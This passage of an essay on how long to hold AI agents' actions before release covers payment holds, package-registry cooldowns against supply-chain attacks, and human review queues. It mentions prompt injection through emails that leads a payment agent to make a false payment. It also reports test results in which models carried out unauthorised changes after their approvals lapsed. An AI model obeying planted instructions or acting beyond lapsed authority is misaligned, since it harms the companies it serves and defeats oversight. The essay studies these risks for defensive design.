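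Having two groups of errors doesn't always create this problem. If each group surfaces at its own steady rate, the saving from another hour can only fall, so it equals the cost at most once. The problem arises only if there is a second wave of detections. *Optimal Abort Policy for Mission-Critical Systems under Imperfect Condition Monitoring* (2025) includes a similar pattern in its model of when to abandon a mission because the equipment may be about to fail. When the time from defect to failure had two peaks, one of the alternative policies consistently cost about 12% more than the proposed one.

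**Partial recovery after release.** If the company recovers half of its losses on average, L falls to $5,000 and the best hold shortens to 7.3 hours. An error caught during the hold may also cost something, for example because the bookkeeper has to correct the payment. L should therefore be the cost of an error after release minus the cost of one caught during the hold.

**False alarms.** A hold also gives people and software time to cancel payments that were fine. Suppose they wrongly cancel 0.5% of sound payments for each additional hour, and each mistake costs $100. That adds $0.50 to the hourly cost of waiting and shortens the best hold to 9.2 hours. False alarms can increase with the length of the hold under the version check that Zheng and colleagues studied, since harmless changes have more time to trigger it. If a single check at the start causes all the false alarms, their number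 doesn't depend on the length of the hold. The best length then stays at 10.1 hours, unless the false alarms make it cheaper to have no hold.

Manufacturers weigh the same two mistakes in burn-in, the practice of running new components for a while before delivery so that weak ones fail in the factory. *Burn-In* (Block and Savits, 1997) surveys the research on how long this should last. *Stochastically Ordered Subpopulations and Optimal Burn-in Procedure* (Cha and Finkelstein, 2009) instead fixes the time and calculates how many failures to allow before discarding a component. In one example, weak components fail five times as often as strong ones, and discarding a strong component counts four times as heavily as passing a weak one. The best policy is to repair each failure and keep any component that fails no more than three times. If the two mistakes counted equally, the formula would allow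 only two failures. Similarly, a company troubled by false alarms could require more than one warning before it cancels a payment, as well as shortening the hold.

### When the inputs are guesses

The main objection to this calculation is that companies rarely know p, L or F for their agents. Insurers have a similar problem. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI systems, bases expected loss on severity, probability and usage, and describes probability as harder to estimate than severity. Insurers can learn about the worst losses by deliberately provoking failures, but the technology changes so quickly that tables of past incident rates would soon be outdated. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) finds that systematic records of insurance claims for agents don't exist yet. It relies on assumed scenarios instead, and uses outside records only to check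 the size of losses.

Tests of agents don't fully solve the problem either. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) calculates risk as the probability that an agent breaks a rule times the expected severity, which has the same form as pL. It scores severity as 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for low, medium or high harm. These scores can help compare agents, but they don't give a company a dollar figure for L.

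How much this matters depends on what a wrong estimate costs. Suppose the company chooses a hold of 10.1 hours from its original estimates, and one of them turns out to be too high or too low by a factor of two:

| True value | Best hold | Cost of the best hold | Cost of the 10.1-hour hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| p or L is half the estimate | 7.3 hours | $22.66 | $24.21 |
| p or L is twice the estimate | 12.9 hours | $33.75 | $36.21 |
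| Detection takes 2 hours on average | 6.4 hours | $16.88 | $20.85 |
| Detection takes 8 hours on average | 14.7 hours | $45.32 | $48.49 |
| An hour's wait costs $1 | 12.9 hours | $16.88 | $18.10 |
| An hour's wait costs $4 | 7.3 hours | $45.32 | $48.41 |

A hold of the wrong length costs at most $4 more than the best one, and always much less than no hold. The best length changes slowly because it depends on p, L and c only through a logarithm. In this example, doubling p adds 2.8 hours, whether p goes from 1% to 2% or from 2% to 4%.

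The shape of F could also be wrong. Awasthi and Chaudhary also describe Ohba's detection curve, which rises slowly, then faster, then levels off. With that curve and the same four-hour average, the best hold is 9.6 hours, half an hour shorter than with steady detection.

Larger or combined mistakes in the company's estimates are more serious. If errors are twice as common as the company thought and take twice as long to surface, the 10.1-hour hold costs $77 per payment, compared with $56 for the best hold. If only one payment in 1,000 is faulty rather than one in 100, the 10.1-hour hold costs $21 per payment, while having no hold would cost only $10. A company that doesn't know which of these two error rates its agent has therefore can't safely rely on the 10-hour hold the formula gives. It could first check a sample of past payments to estimate the rate.

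A study of Ebola monitoring, this time using real data, also found that the best period changed only modestly with the inputs. In *Quantifying the Risk and Cost of Active Monitoring for Infectious Diseases*, Reich, Lessler and colleagues (2018) used records from New York City to estimate how long health officials should check daily on people who might have been exposed. They balanced a cost of $10 to $20 per person per day, plus the cost of false alarms, against the cost of missing a case. The best period was about 21 days for people with a 1 in 10,000 chance of developing Ebola and about 31 days for people with a 1 in 1,000 chance, so a tenfold increase in risk lengthened it by only about half. Doubling the upper estimate of the daily cost shortened either period by two to three days, as did halving the number of further infections assumed for each missed case.

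Reich and colleagues also had to guess at their probabilities, because none of the people New York monitored developed Ebola. They used four cases from across the United States and an estimate of how many people had been monitored. The monitored people also weren't confined, so the study supports a way of calculating how long to wait and watch, but not any particular length of hold for an agent's actions.

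Even rough estimates can rule out some holds. Suppose the company knows only that between 0.1% and 1% of payments are faulty, that a faulty one loses between $1,000 and $10,000, and that each hour of waiting costs at least $2. Then pL/c is at most 50 hours, so a three-day hold would cost more than it could save, whatever F is. If the first useful check comes after three days, the company should either add an earlier one or release the payments immediately.

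The company can also use the calculation to decide what to improve. In the original example, halving the time to detection saves $11.33 per payment, about twice as much as halving the error rate, which saves $5.55. If errors take 50 hours to surface, halving the error rate saves more. It saves $50, compared with about $15 for halving the time to detection, because no hold is worthwhile and the company pays for every error in full.

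## Whether waiting reveals errors by itself

The calculation takes F(t), the share of errors noticed within time t, as given. But F rises only if someone or something is checking for errors. If the bookkeeper stopped comparing payments with invoices, the wrong €7,400 payment would go unnoticed however long it was held. F would stay at zero, so the company would do best not to hold payments at all.

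Software packages offer the best-documented test of whether waiting reveals errors by itself, because people who delay installing a package often don't check it themselves. A package is reusable code that its maintainers publish in a public registry, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. Most programs rely on many packages, and automated tools keep them up to date. For example, Dependabot, from the code-hosting company GitHub, looks for new versions and proposes each one as a change to a project's code. Coding agents also install and update packages. A cooldown makes a tool ignore a new version until it has been public for some time, usually a few days.

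Malicious code can copy passwords as soon as it runs, and removing the package afterwards doesn't get them back, so a cooldown delays the installation.

### What happens during a cooldown

In September 2025, an attacker stole the login details of one npm maintainer and published malicious versions of chalk, debug and around a dozen other packages, which together have more than 2 billion downloads a week. The code rewrote cryptocurrency wallet addresses inside browser apps. According to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*, the versions were available for about two hours before the community caught them and npm removed them. That is long enough for an automated tool to find and propose a new version. A tool with a three-day cooldown would not have proposed the malicious versions, because npm removed them well before the three days were up.

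Other people find the malicious code, and the registry removes it. The waiting project does nothing to expose the attack and benefits only because it hasn't installed the code yet.

The March 2026 attack on axios, another JavaScript package, shows that detecting a fault doesn't immediately stop it. According to Heffner's *patch fast let it bake*, the security firm Socket flagged the malicious release about six minutes after publication. Google says the malicious versions were gone from npm within three hours. A project with a one-hour cooldown could have installed a version that a scanner had already flagged. A one-day cooldown would have avoided the malicious release, as Datadog Security Labs' *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* points out. A tool that checked Socket's findings directly could have rejected it within minutes.

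Coding agents can install a new version without any person deciding to. GitGuardian's *Supply chain attacks every other morning* describes an agent that updated the list of exact package versions in an experimental machine-learning project. The update brought in a malicious version of LiteLLM, a Python package for calling language models, and the malware ran. The company's monitoring didn't cover the project, but an unusual load on the system eventually revealed the infection. A cooldown could have prevented this, but only if it applied to the command the agent used. A setting in one project's files doesn't cover packages that a person or an agent installs separately.

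### Three days or seven

The best-known argument for waiting a week is *We should all be using dependency cooldowns* (November 2025) by William Woodruff, writing as yossarian. He examined how long attackers exploited a package before being detected in ten prominent attacks from 2024 and 2025. In eight of the ten, it was less than a week. A 14-day cooldown would have stopped all but one, according to a passage that *on dependency cooldowns* (insanitybit, 2025) quotes and disputes. The exception must be the backdoor in xz, a widely used compression tool, because that took about five weeks to find.

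Woodruff's figure of an 80–90% reduction in exposure is too precise for ten cases. Even in a random sample, eight out of ten would be compatible with a true share from about 44% to 97%. The sample also wasn't random, because Woodruff chose prominent attacks. Like the press reports of deleted databases, the list can't include cases that nobody has discovered.

GitHub chose a shorter period, three days, when it made a cooldown the default for Dependabot in July 2026. It cites a review of 21 widely reported incidents between 2018 and 2026, in which registries removed malicious versions of axios, ua-parser-js and other packages within hours. GitHub says a cooldown could have filtered out most of these short-lived releases, but gives no count. It considers three days long enough to outlast most such attacks without delaying updates more than necessary, and notes that others had chosen the same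 period. The review is only partly independent of Woodruff's list, because both include the attack on Solana's web3.js package. GitHub's database would be a better basis for choosing between three days and seven. It gained more than 6,500 reports of npm malware in the year to May 2026, and someone could measure how long a random sample of those packages stayed available.

The default exempts security updates, which repair known weaknesses. GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) explains that Dependabot still proposes them immediately so that critical fixes aren't delayed. Once a fix is public, attackers can study it to learn what it repairs, then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. An hour's delay therefore does much more harm for a security update than for a new feature.

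But the exemption gives attackers a way around the cooldown. An attacker could publish a malicious version and report a vulnerability in the previous one, insanitybit argues, so that projects hurry to install the malicious version. Woodruff answers that a maintainer has to approve a security advisory on GitHub, but concedes that this safeguard fails if the attacker has fully taken over the maintainer's account.

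Until July 2026, projects had to switch the cooldown on themselves. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot during the ten months after the option became generally available in July 2025. Only 135 (9%) adopted it. A project can use different settings for different kinds of package, and the adopters had 251 configurations in place at the end. Of these, 97.2% set a general delay, and 64.3% of the general delays were seven days. Fewer than 10% set a separate delay for any one type of update, such as small bug fixes or major new versions.

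The popularity of seven days doesn't show that it works best, and Tanaka and colleagues say their study establishes neither three days nor seven as optimal. Of the 75 projects that adopted a cooldown purely for security, 43 did so after a warning from an automatic checker such as zizmor. A reader commenting on Woodruff's post thanks him for his work on zizmor, so some of these projects were probably following his advice rather than comparing different lengths. Adopters do seem to have found the wait tolerable. None had dropped the cooldown entirely by the end of the study, and all six changes to the length of a general delay raised it from three or four days to seven.

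Time alone does remove a risk in one case. Renovate, a tool similar to Dependabot, added a delay option in 2019 because npm lets publishers withdraw a version within 72 hours, which could break any project that had already adopted it. The right to withdraw expires after 72 hours whether or not anyone has looked at the code, but waiting alone doesn't remove the risk from malicious code.

### If everyone waited

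In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, Cal Paterson objects that projects with a cooldown rely on other people getting hacked. A cooldown works only if someone discovers the malicious version before the cooldown ends, and Paterson assumes that the people who discover it are those who install new versions immediately and get hacked. On that assumption, the more people wait, the fewer are left to raise the alarm, and if everyone waited three days, nobody would notice a malicious version until the fourth.

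Brockmeier (2026) reports in *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* that that last step worried some of Woodruff's readers. Paterson objects mainly on moral grounds. Even if some people always go first, he doesn't want his security to depend on their getting hacked.

In a discussion that carlana started about Paterson's essay, Woodruff disputes the assumption about who makes the discoveries. He says that people who wait are mainly free-riding on security firms, which make money by finding malware quickly. He cites the attacks on LiteLLM and the security scanner Trivy, which scanning firms detected. Some users were harmed, but he says that the timely discovery didn't depend on them. He also thinks it's unrealistic to expect everyone to wait, because some people always want the newest version.

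How far this answers the objection depends on how much the scanners find without help. Suppose that each person who installs a malicious version early has a 1 in 1,000 chance of noticing it during the cooldown, and that scanners independently find 80% of malicious versions in that time. (Both numbers are invented.)

| People who install early | Found without scanners | Found with scanners |
|---|---|---|
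| 3,000 | 95% | 99% |
| 300 | 26% | 85% |
| None | 0% | 80% |

If nobody installs early, the share of attacks found falls to zero without scanners but only to 80% with them. The remaining fifth would be the attacks that scanners can't recognise, probably the most sophisticated ones. The xz backdoor seems to have been one of these. A participant in the discussion of Woodruff's post recalls that a user running a test version of the Debian operating system found it after noticing that remote logins had become slower. The free-rider objection still partly holds for such attacks.

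### A queue at the registry

Paterson replied that if scanners find the attacks anyway, the early victims are harmed needlessly. He wants registries to separate publication, when a maintainer hands over a new version, from distribution, when the public can install it. In between, the version would sit in an upload queue, where scanners could examine it, anyone could read a list of the changes, and volunteers could try it. Debian already does something similar, holding new packages for two to ten days before they enter its "testing" distribution.

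A queue would protect everyone, including someone who installs a single package by hand. Projects wouldn't have to configure anything, whereas cooldown settings currently go by at least ten different names across tools (Nesbitt, 2026, *Package Managers Need to Cool Down*). The registry could also notify a package's maintainers that a release had entered the queue, which might be as useful as the scanning. Paterson says that in most of these attacks the whole release was unauthorised, so a maintainer notified of a release they never made could tell that something was wrong without reading any code.

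Woodruff agrees that a queue is better in principle but expects registries to resist it, because they would have to decide which urgent fixes could skip the wait. A queue would also slow honest maintainers. One of Brockmeier's readers describes changing a small package and then needing the change in three or four others, each dependent on the last. With a three-day queue and no exceptions, a change passing through four packages in turn would take 12 days. When Brockmeier wrote in April 2026, registries such as PyPI had announced no plans for a queue.

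A commenter on *Dependency cooldowns are unfair; we should use phased rollouts instead* imagines a registry that shows each new version only to security scanners and makes it public once they approve it. The registry would hold each version until it was checked, and most versions might get through much faster than in three days. But scanners would find nothing in either a sound version or a well-hidden attack, so the registry would still have to decide how much scanning was enough.

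### Attackers who wait too

The attacks in these counts mostly date from a time when few projects waited, and insanitybit objects that nobody knows how attackers will behave once waiting is normal. A participant in the discussion of Woodruff's post describes one likely change, in which attackers program malicious code to do nothing until the usual cooldown has passed. People who install it early would then have nothing to notice. Scanners could still read the code or run it on a machine whose clock is set to a later date, but attackers could get around the changed clock by taking the time from the internet.

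Another participant answers that attackers already want to stay undetected for as long as possible, so cooldowns shouldn't change their behaviour much. This is convincing about hiding code from scanners, which helps attackers whether or not anyone waits, but less convincing about delaying the attack. An attacker who expects to be caught within hours has a reason to delay only if the targets wait before installing. Woodruff expects cooldowns to remain fairly effective, partly because attackers can't easily stay hidden for longer. An attack on a popular package does more damage at once but tends to be caught sooner. He accepts that his figure describes past attacks and that defences weaken over time, but says he would have considered even half the measured effect a very good result.

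Some attackers have already waited longer than any practical cooldown. According to Cuttlesoft's *four supply chain attacks in three weeks is not a coincidence* (2026), someone bought more than 30 WordPress plugins, put a backdoor in them and left it unused for eight months. GitHub acknowledges that a cooldown does little against dormant backdoors, sabotage by maintainers or a compromised build system. A cooldown also can't help when an attacker moves an existing version label to different code, because there is no new version to delay (Schneider, *Dependency cooldowns*, 2026).

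Unlike an agent that makes an honest mistake, someone who manipulates the agent can plan around the length of the hold. Suppose an attacker can plant instructions in the emails that the company's payment agent reads, and knows that payments are held for one day. The attacker could have the agent create a false payment on Friday evening, so that it goes out before anyone is back in the office.

### Actions that nobody else can see

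Package cooldowns work as well as they do because everyone receives the same file. Many people can examine it, and one discovery protects everyone else once the registry removes the version. This makes it worthwhile for firms to scan every new release. The €7,400 payment is in one company's queue, where no security firm examines it. The supplier might notice that the amount is wrong, but only after the money arrives. As with a package that nobody installs early or scans, there is no chance of discovering the error during the hold unless the company checks the payment itself.

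Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* criticises cooldowns for assuming that the wider community will eventually notice a problem. Sonatype sells a product that inspects packages, so it has an interest in making this criticism, and the assumption has mostly held for widely used packages. But it would be false for a company's own payments. A company that held its payments for three days because Dependabot waits three days would have no equivalent of the scanners that check public packages during that time.

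The company therefore has to build its own check into the hold, such as the bookkeeper's comparison with the invoices. The notice that Paterson suggests for maintainers would also work if it told the employee who ordered the goods that €7,400 will go to the supplier the next morning. An employee who remembers agreeing to €2,400 could spot the error without looking anything up, but a notice sent to a shared inbox that nobody reads would not help.

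Paterson has applied the same idea to agents in a side project called Soapstones, a public collection of notes in which AI agents record how to do things such as looking up exchange rates. An agent might include a secret access key in a note by mistake, or an attacker might plant harmful instructions for other agents. Paterson therefore has each note wait for two reviews. Moderators look for attacks, and the agent's owner decides whether the agent should publish the note. Paterson reports no results, so it isn't known how many bad notes the reviews would stop.

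Even when an action is public, its errors may go unnoticed or unreported. If an agent publishes a package with an ordinary bug, malware scanners will probably let it through. If an agent lists a product online at far too low a price, customers will notice quickly, but they are more likely to place an order than to report the mistake. For each kind of action, the company should be able to say who or what would notice an error before release, and from what information. If it can't, it should release the action immediately or add a check, because a hold would delay the action without catching errors.

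## What waiting costs

The calculation of the best hold assumed that every hour of delay costs the same amount, $2 in the payment example. Many actions lose value less evenly. How the loss builds up over time can change the best hold as much as the size of the loss does, even leaving aside how users react to waiting.

### How the loss builds up

Some delays cost a steady amount, as when a supplier charges interest on a late payment. Other actions have a deadline. If an auction closes at 4:00 p.m., an agent's bid is worth as much at 3:59 as at 10:00 that morning, but nothing at 4:01. A quote for a customer who has asked several firms loses value quickly at first, because another firm may answer first. Once several others have answered, another hour's delay makes little difference.

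When a security fix is held, harm continues until the fix takes effect. Zheng and colleagues' test operations include replacing a compromised credential, such as a stolen password. During a hold, the thief can keep using the password, and the damage per hour may rise as the thief gets into more systems.

The table applies these patterns to the errors in the payment example, which cost $100 per action without a hold and take four hours on average to surface. (All the costs are invented.)

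| Action | Cost of waiting | Best hold | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payment | $2 an hour | 10.1 hours | $28.21 |
| Auction bid | Nothing for six hours, then the bid's whole value | 6 hours | $22.31 |
| Quote | $40, mostly in the first two hours, plus $1 an hour | 12.9 hours | $56.88 |
| Replacing a stolen password | $50 an hour | None | $100.00 |

The company should hold the bid until just before the deadline, because waiting costs nothing until then. The length of the hold therefore depends on when the agent produces the bid. A bid produced 20 minutes before the deadline can be held for only 20 minutes, which is enough to catch 8% of errors. The other errors still cost $92 on average, so the company should submit the bid only if it's worth more than that.

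For the quote, a short hold is worse than none. After one hour, the company has lost $26 to the delay and saved only $22 by catching errors. A hold of about 13 hours is much better, because the quick loss soon stops growing while the company keeps catching errors. If the quick loss were $90 instead of $40, the company should send the quote immediately.

Each hour's delay in replacing the password costs $50 and saves at most $22, so the agent should replace it at once. If the company doesn't trust the agent with the whole job, it could let the agent suspend the account immediately, since a suspension is easy to reverse, and hold only the permanent change.

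### When the answer doesn't exist yet

*FinalityBench* (Sharma, 2026) measured what agents lose by waiting and by not waiting when there is a deadline. A simulated merchant's agent handles an order whose card charge is still pending. It can ship the goods, refund the customer, retry the charge, hand the case to an analyst or wait. It can't take back a shipment or a refund.

The agent can read four systems: the payment processor's status record, the company's ledger, its order system and the bank feed. They often disagree for minutes, because messages to them arrive late, twice or not at all. The agent can also query an authoritative source, which returns "unknown" until the charge succeeds or fails, and then returns the correct result. The goods must leave within eight minutes, or the customer cancels.

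In one case, the charge succeeds three minutes after the agent takes over, but the processor's status record never receives the message about it. An agent that relies on that record may conclude that the money hasn't arrived and charge the customer twice. An agent that waits three minutes and queries the authoritative source can ship with almost five minutes to spare.

The benchmark has 321 tasks, of which 90 form 45 pairs. At the moment of decision, the four systems look the same for both tasks in a pair, and the authoritative source returns "unknown" for both. But one charge will succeed and the other will fail, so the agent should ship in one case and not in the other. Sharma ran nine hand-written policies five times on every task, 14,445 runs in all. One of the nine knows in advance when and how each charge will turn out, and Sharma measured the losses of the others against it. Four of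 those others show the pattern:

| Policy | Exactly right | Mean excess loss | Mean excess loss on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the authoritative answer | 85.4% | $31.37 | $103.91 |
| Ship on the first sign of a charge | 65.7% | $163.61 | $253.53 |
| Alternate between reading the systems and deciding | 54.0% | $128.19 | $116.97 |
| Follow the majority of the four systems | 33.5% | $229.06 | $171.02 |

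Shipping on the first sign is often right because most charges succeed. On the pairs, where half the charges fail, it did slightly worse than choosing at random. It lost an average of $393.99 when the charge failed and $113.07 when it succeeded. The waiting policy lost only $8.40 when the charge failed, but when the charge succeeded it lost $199.42, more than shipping on the first sign did.

Nearly all of the waiting policy's losses came from charges that resolved after the customer's deadline. The policy never got these cases exactly right, and they cost $245.16 each. Judging by the averages, they made up about one task in eight.

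A better check wouldn't have helped in these cases. The €7,400 payment was wrong from the start and the invoice showed it, so a faster comparison could have shortened that hold. But a pending charge has no outcome yet for a program or an extra bookkeeper to find, so the merchant can only negotiate a later deadline or decide without knowing. In Sharma's simulation, goods cost 60% of the order value, so shipping a $100 order earns $40 if the charge succeeds and loses $60 if it fails. Leaving out fees, shipping at the deadline without an answer makes money on average only if the charge has more than a 60% chance of success. The policy that ships on the first sign was right in only half of these late cases.

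Sharma also tried 45 combinations of the cost of goods, the fee for a customer dispute and the cost of handing a case to an analyst. In all 45, the waiting policy beat every other policy that lacked advance knowledge, but the full ranking of the nine policies stayed the same in only 20. Sharma didn't vary the deadline in this test, and a shorter one would leave more charges unresolved when it passed.

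Three of Google's Gemini models attempted a subset of 86 runs. Gemini 3.6 Flash and the waiting policy were each exactly right in 93.0% of them, but the model lost $13.99 per run while the policy lost $6.30. The smallest model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was right in 64.0%. The models queried the authoritative source in 99.6% of runs without being told which tool to prefer, and took an irreversible step too early in only 0.4%. On the pairs, they tended to lose money by being too cautious. Their instructions explained that a pending charge has no outcome yet, which may have helped.

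FinalityBench is a synthetic benchmark by a single author, with assumed costs and one pending charge per order. Its waiting policy also relies on a source that is never wrong, which a real merchant may not have. The benchmark gives good reason to wait for an answer that will arrive in time, but its dollar figures don't apply to real merchants.

### Work that waits behind a hold

A hold also delays whatever depends on the held action. Suppose an agent orders a part, books a mechanic for the delivery date and then tells the customer when the mechanic will come. Each step needs the result of the one before, so a ten-minute hold on each delays the message to the customer by 30 minutes. If the three actions were independent, the agent could submit them together, and the holds would add only ten minutes.

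The agent can also do other work during a hold. If it has eight minutes of unrelated work for each hold, the whole job finishes only six minutes later, although the customer still waits the extra 30 minutes. It could draft the message to the customer assuming the order will go through, but it would have to redo the draft if someone cancelled the order.

Zhang's system for personal computers allows this kind of parallel work. When an action needs approval, the system logs it, reserves the resources it will use and tells the agent that it is on hold. The agent can keep submitting actions that don't need approval. When a person approves the held action, the system resubmits it from the beginning without counting its resources twice. The software takes about a thousandth of a second per action, so almost all the delay comes from waiting for the person.

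The reserved resources limit how many actions can wait at once. In one of Zhang's tests, an agent had a budget of 100 units and each change used 15. Held actions count against the budget just as completed ones do, so such an agent could have at most six changes on hold, and the system would refuse a seventh.

### Approvals and facts that go out of date

When several actions wait together, releasing one can invalidate the approval of another. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) had five language models update tickets through LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents. In one task, every model submitted two changes to the same ticket at once and received approval for both. The first change altered the ticket, so the second approval referred to a version that no longer existed. LangChain made the second change anyway in all five cases. With an added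 check at release, the system refused the second change in all five cases, and three of the models then obtained new approval.

Similar faults have occurred in real products. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories, all for faults since fixed, from the coding agents Cursor and Claude Code and the agent software OpenClaw. In 12 of them, the product did something the approval had never covered, such as running a command with hidden arguments. In the other five, something changed after the approval, for example the contents of an approved script. A longer hold gives more time for such changes, but it makes no difference to an approval that never covered the action. (Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so they don't show how common either fault is across products.)

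One might hope that an agent would notice when its approval had lapsed. Santos-Grueiro tested this on 18 tasks in which the approval, or something it depended on, changed while the agent was working. The instructions told the agent to act only if the approval and its conditions still held. The table shows how many runs, out of 36 unless stated otherwise, ended with an unauthorised change:

| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Tool for checking status |
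|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |

Fable has fewer runs because its provider's filter refused the others. An agent that received no signal could not see some of the changes. But the four models with complete results also each went ahead in 8 to 13 of the 14 cases where rereading the records would have revealed the change. Notices helped every model. The status tool made a large difference only for GPT-5.6 Sol, which used it after the change in 34 of its 36 runs.

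Even a careful agent can't respond to a change that comes after its last step. In another test, LangChain carried out approved actions without giving the model another turn, and it made all 28 changes whose authority had lapsed by then. A check at the moment of execution refused all 28, as its rules required. In a separate timing test, Santos-Grueiro's checking software added less than a millisecond on average to an operation of about 50 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with any hold long enough for a person to act.

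Deciding what to recheck is harder. Zheng and colleagues tested several rules on a real database, using 16 operations such as deleting a file or granting someone access. They made harmless or harmful changes just before an operation took effect.

| Condition for release | Actions blocked after harmless changes | Unsafe actions, all tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45.5% |
| Nothing in the system has changed | 100% | 0% |
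| The record has the same version number | 80% | 0% |
| The facts the action depends on still hold | 0% | 0% |

The last rule did best, but only on the facts its designers had listed. Zheng and colleagues also tried five hazards that weren't on the list, such as an expired approval or an exhausted quota, and the rule let all five through. The version check stopped three of them, because those three had changed the record. A company that isn't sure it has listed every relevant fact could let an action through if nothing has changed, and ask a person to review it if only the version number has changed.

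The version check rejects more actions unnecessarily as the hold gets longer. If a record changes harmlessly once a day on average, at random times, the check would reject 0.7% of actions after a ten-minute hold and 63% after a one-day hold. If every rejected action had to start a new one-day hold, an action would need 2.7 attempts on average, which would take almost three days.

An agent may also retry an action that was rejected. When Zheng and colleagues told models only that the version had changed and gave them a possibly outdated copy of the data, the models retried in 48.2% of 1,839 cases, although no retry was safe. When the notice named the condition that had failed and its current value, they retried in 1.6% of cases.

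If the system rechecks an action and releases it in a separate step, something can change in between. When Zheng and colleagues forced a change into that gap, the separate check was no better than having no check. But at most 0.2% of actions were unsafe when changes came at random times. Most of the danger in a long hold therefore comes from the hours before the check, and even a simple check just before release removes most of it.

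### Queues for human review

If a hold lasts until a person has reviewed the action, its length depends on how busy that person is. Suppose one reviewer can handle μ actions an hour and λ arrive. If actions arrive at random and review times follow the usual exponential pattern, the mean time from arrival to decision is

1 / (μ − λ) hours.

For a reviewer who can handle ten an hour, this gives:

| Arrivals per hour | Share of time spent reviewing | Mean time to a decision |
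|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 12 minutes |
| 8 | 80% | 30 minutes |
| 9 | 90% | 1 hour |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 hours |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 hours |
| 10 or more | 100% | Grows without limit |

At eight arrivals an hour, the reviewer is free a fifth of the time, but an action still waits 24 minutes on average for its six-minute review. This is because actions sometimes arrive close together, and a reviewer with little spare time clears the backlog slowly. Agents that submit work in bursts would make the wait longer. At 9.5 arrivals an hour, adding a second reviewer to the same queue would cut the mean time, including the review, from two hours to under eight minutes.

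*Queue & AI* (2026) points out that more thorough reviews also lengthen the queue. At eight arrivals an hour, spending seven minutes on each review instead of six raises the mean time to a decision from 30 minutes to 105 minutes.

Each action sent for review also delays others. When eight actions arrive an hour, one more adds about 2.5 hours of total waiting, of which only half an hour is its own. At 9.5 an hour, it adds 40 hours. If waiting costs $2 an hour, one more review at 9.5 arrivals an hour costs $80 in delays, so the company shouldn't review actions whose expected loss is below $80. *Queue & AI* reaches a similar rule that a review is worthwhile only if the chance of an error exceeds a threshold. The delays could cost more than $80 if, as *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) assumes, the cost per hour rises faster and faster as the queue grows, for example through missed service deadlines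 and lost customers.

Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, uses the formula for several reviewers to test whether human oversight is quick enough to work. If the expected wait is longer than the time in which someone could still undo the action cheaply, the review is too slow. In Besanson's example, purchase orders of €50,000 or more wait up to ten minutes for a manager, and the system denies them if nobody decides in time. But an average within the limit isn't enough. With one manager who handles ten orders an hour and receives four, the mean time to a decision is exactly ten minutes, yet 37% of orders would take longer, and the system would deny the sound ones among them too. (The true share would be somewhat lower, because expired orders leave the queue.)

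*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer. Above that load, the company should slow the process down, pause less important agents or add reviewers. Slowing down helps only if the agents then submit fewer actions, because the queue keeps growing as long as they submit more than the reviewers can handle.

All these calculations assume that reviewers work just as carefully no matter how long the queue is. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The study covers 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they become part of the product, from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level,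 but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |

The company avoided an ever-growing queue by reviewing less. Reviews of AI-written changes took longer than those of other changes, but most of the extra load went into approvals without comment, which roughly doubled for the typical reviewer. The figures don't prove that reviewers became careless, since an approval without comment can follow a careful reading, but developers' own accounts make it plausible. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), which includes interviews with 24 developers with a high review load, reports that the growing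 volume leads to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews.

Public projects show a similar tendency. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers AI-related code from 224 organisations. People typically reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. Comments per thousand lines fell for all kinds of changes.

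He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed, or in bug fixes soon after AI-written changes. That is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures miss faults nobody has noticed yet. Developers can also usually repair a faulty code change after accepting it, whereas a company may never recover a wrong payment. If payment reviewers coped with overload in the same way, the average hold could stay short while F(t), the share of errors caught, fell. A company that tracked only waiting times would miss this decline, so *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also recommends testing reviewers with planted errors.

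## How users respond to being made to wait

People who have to wait for an agent's action tend to put up with the delay despite their irritation, approve whatever is pending without looking, or bypass the hold. Suppose a clerk dislikes her company's one-day hold on payments. If she only complains, the hold works as well as before. If the system lets her release payments early and she approves all of them to clear the list, a mistaken €7,400 payment goes out with the rest. If she pays suppliers through the bank's website, her payments never enter the queue.

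Most of the evidence on these responses concerns permission prompts, which stop the agent until someone answers. A silent timed hold requires no attention, so it may tire people less and irritate only those who need the result soon. In Tanaka and colleagues' study, for example, all the projects that adopted a Dependabot cooldown kept one, though these projects had chosen to wait in the first place. But if a silent hold releases actions by default, someone who never opens the queue in effect approves everything in it without looking.

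### Irritation

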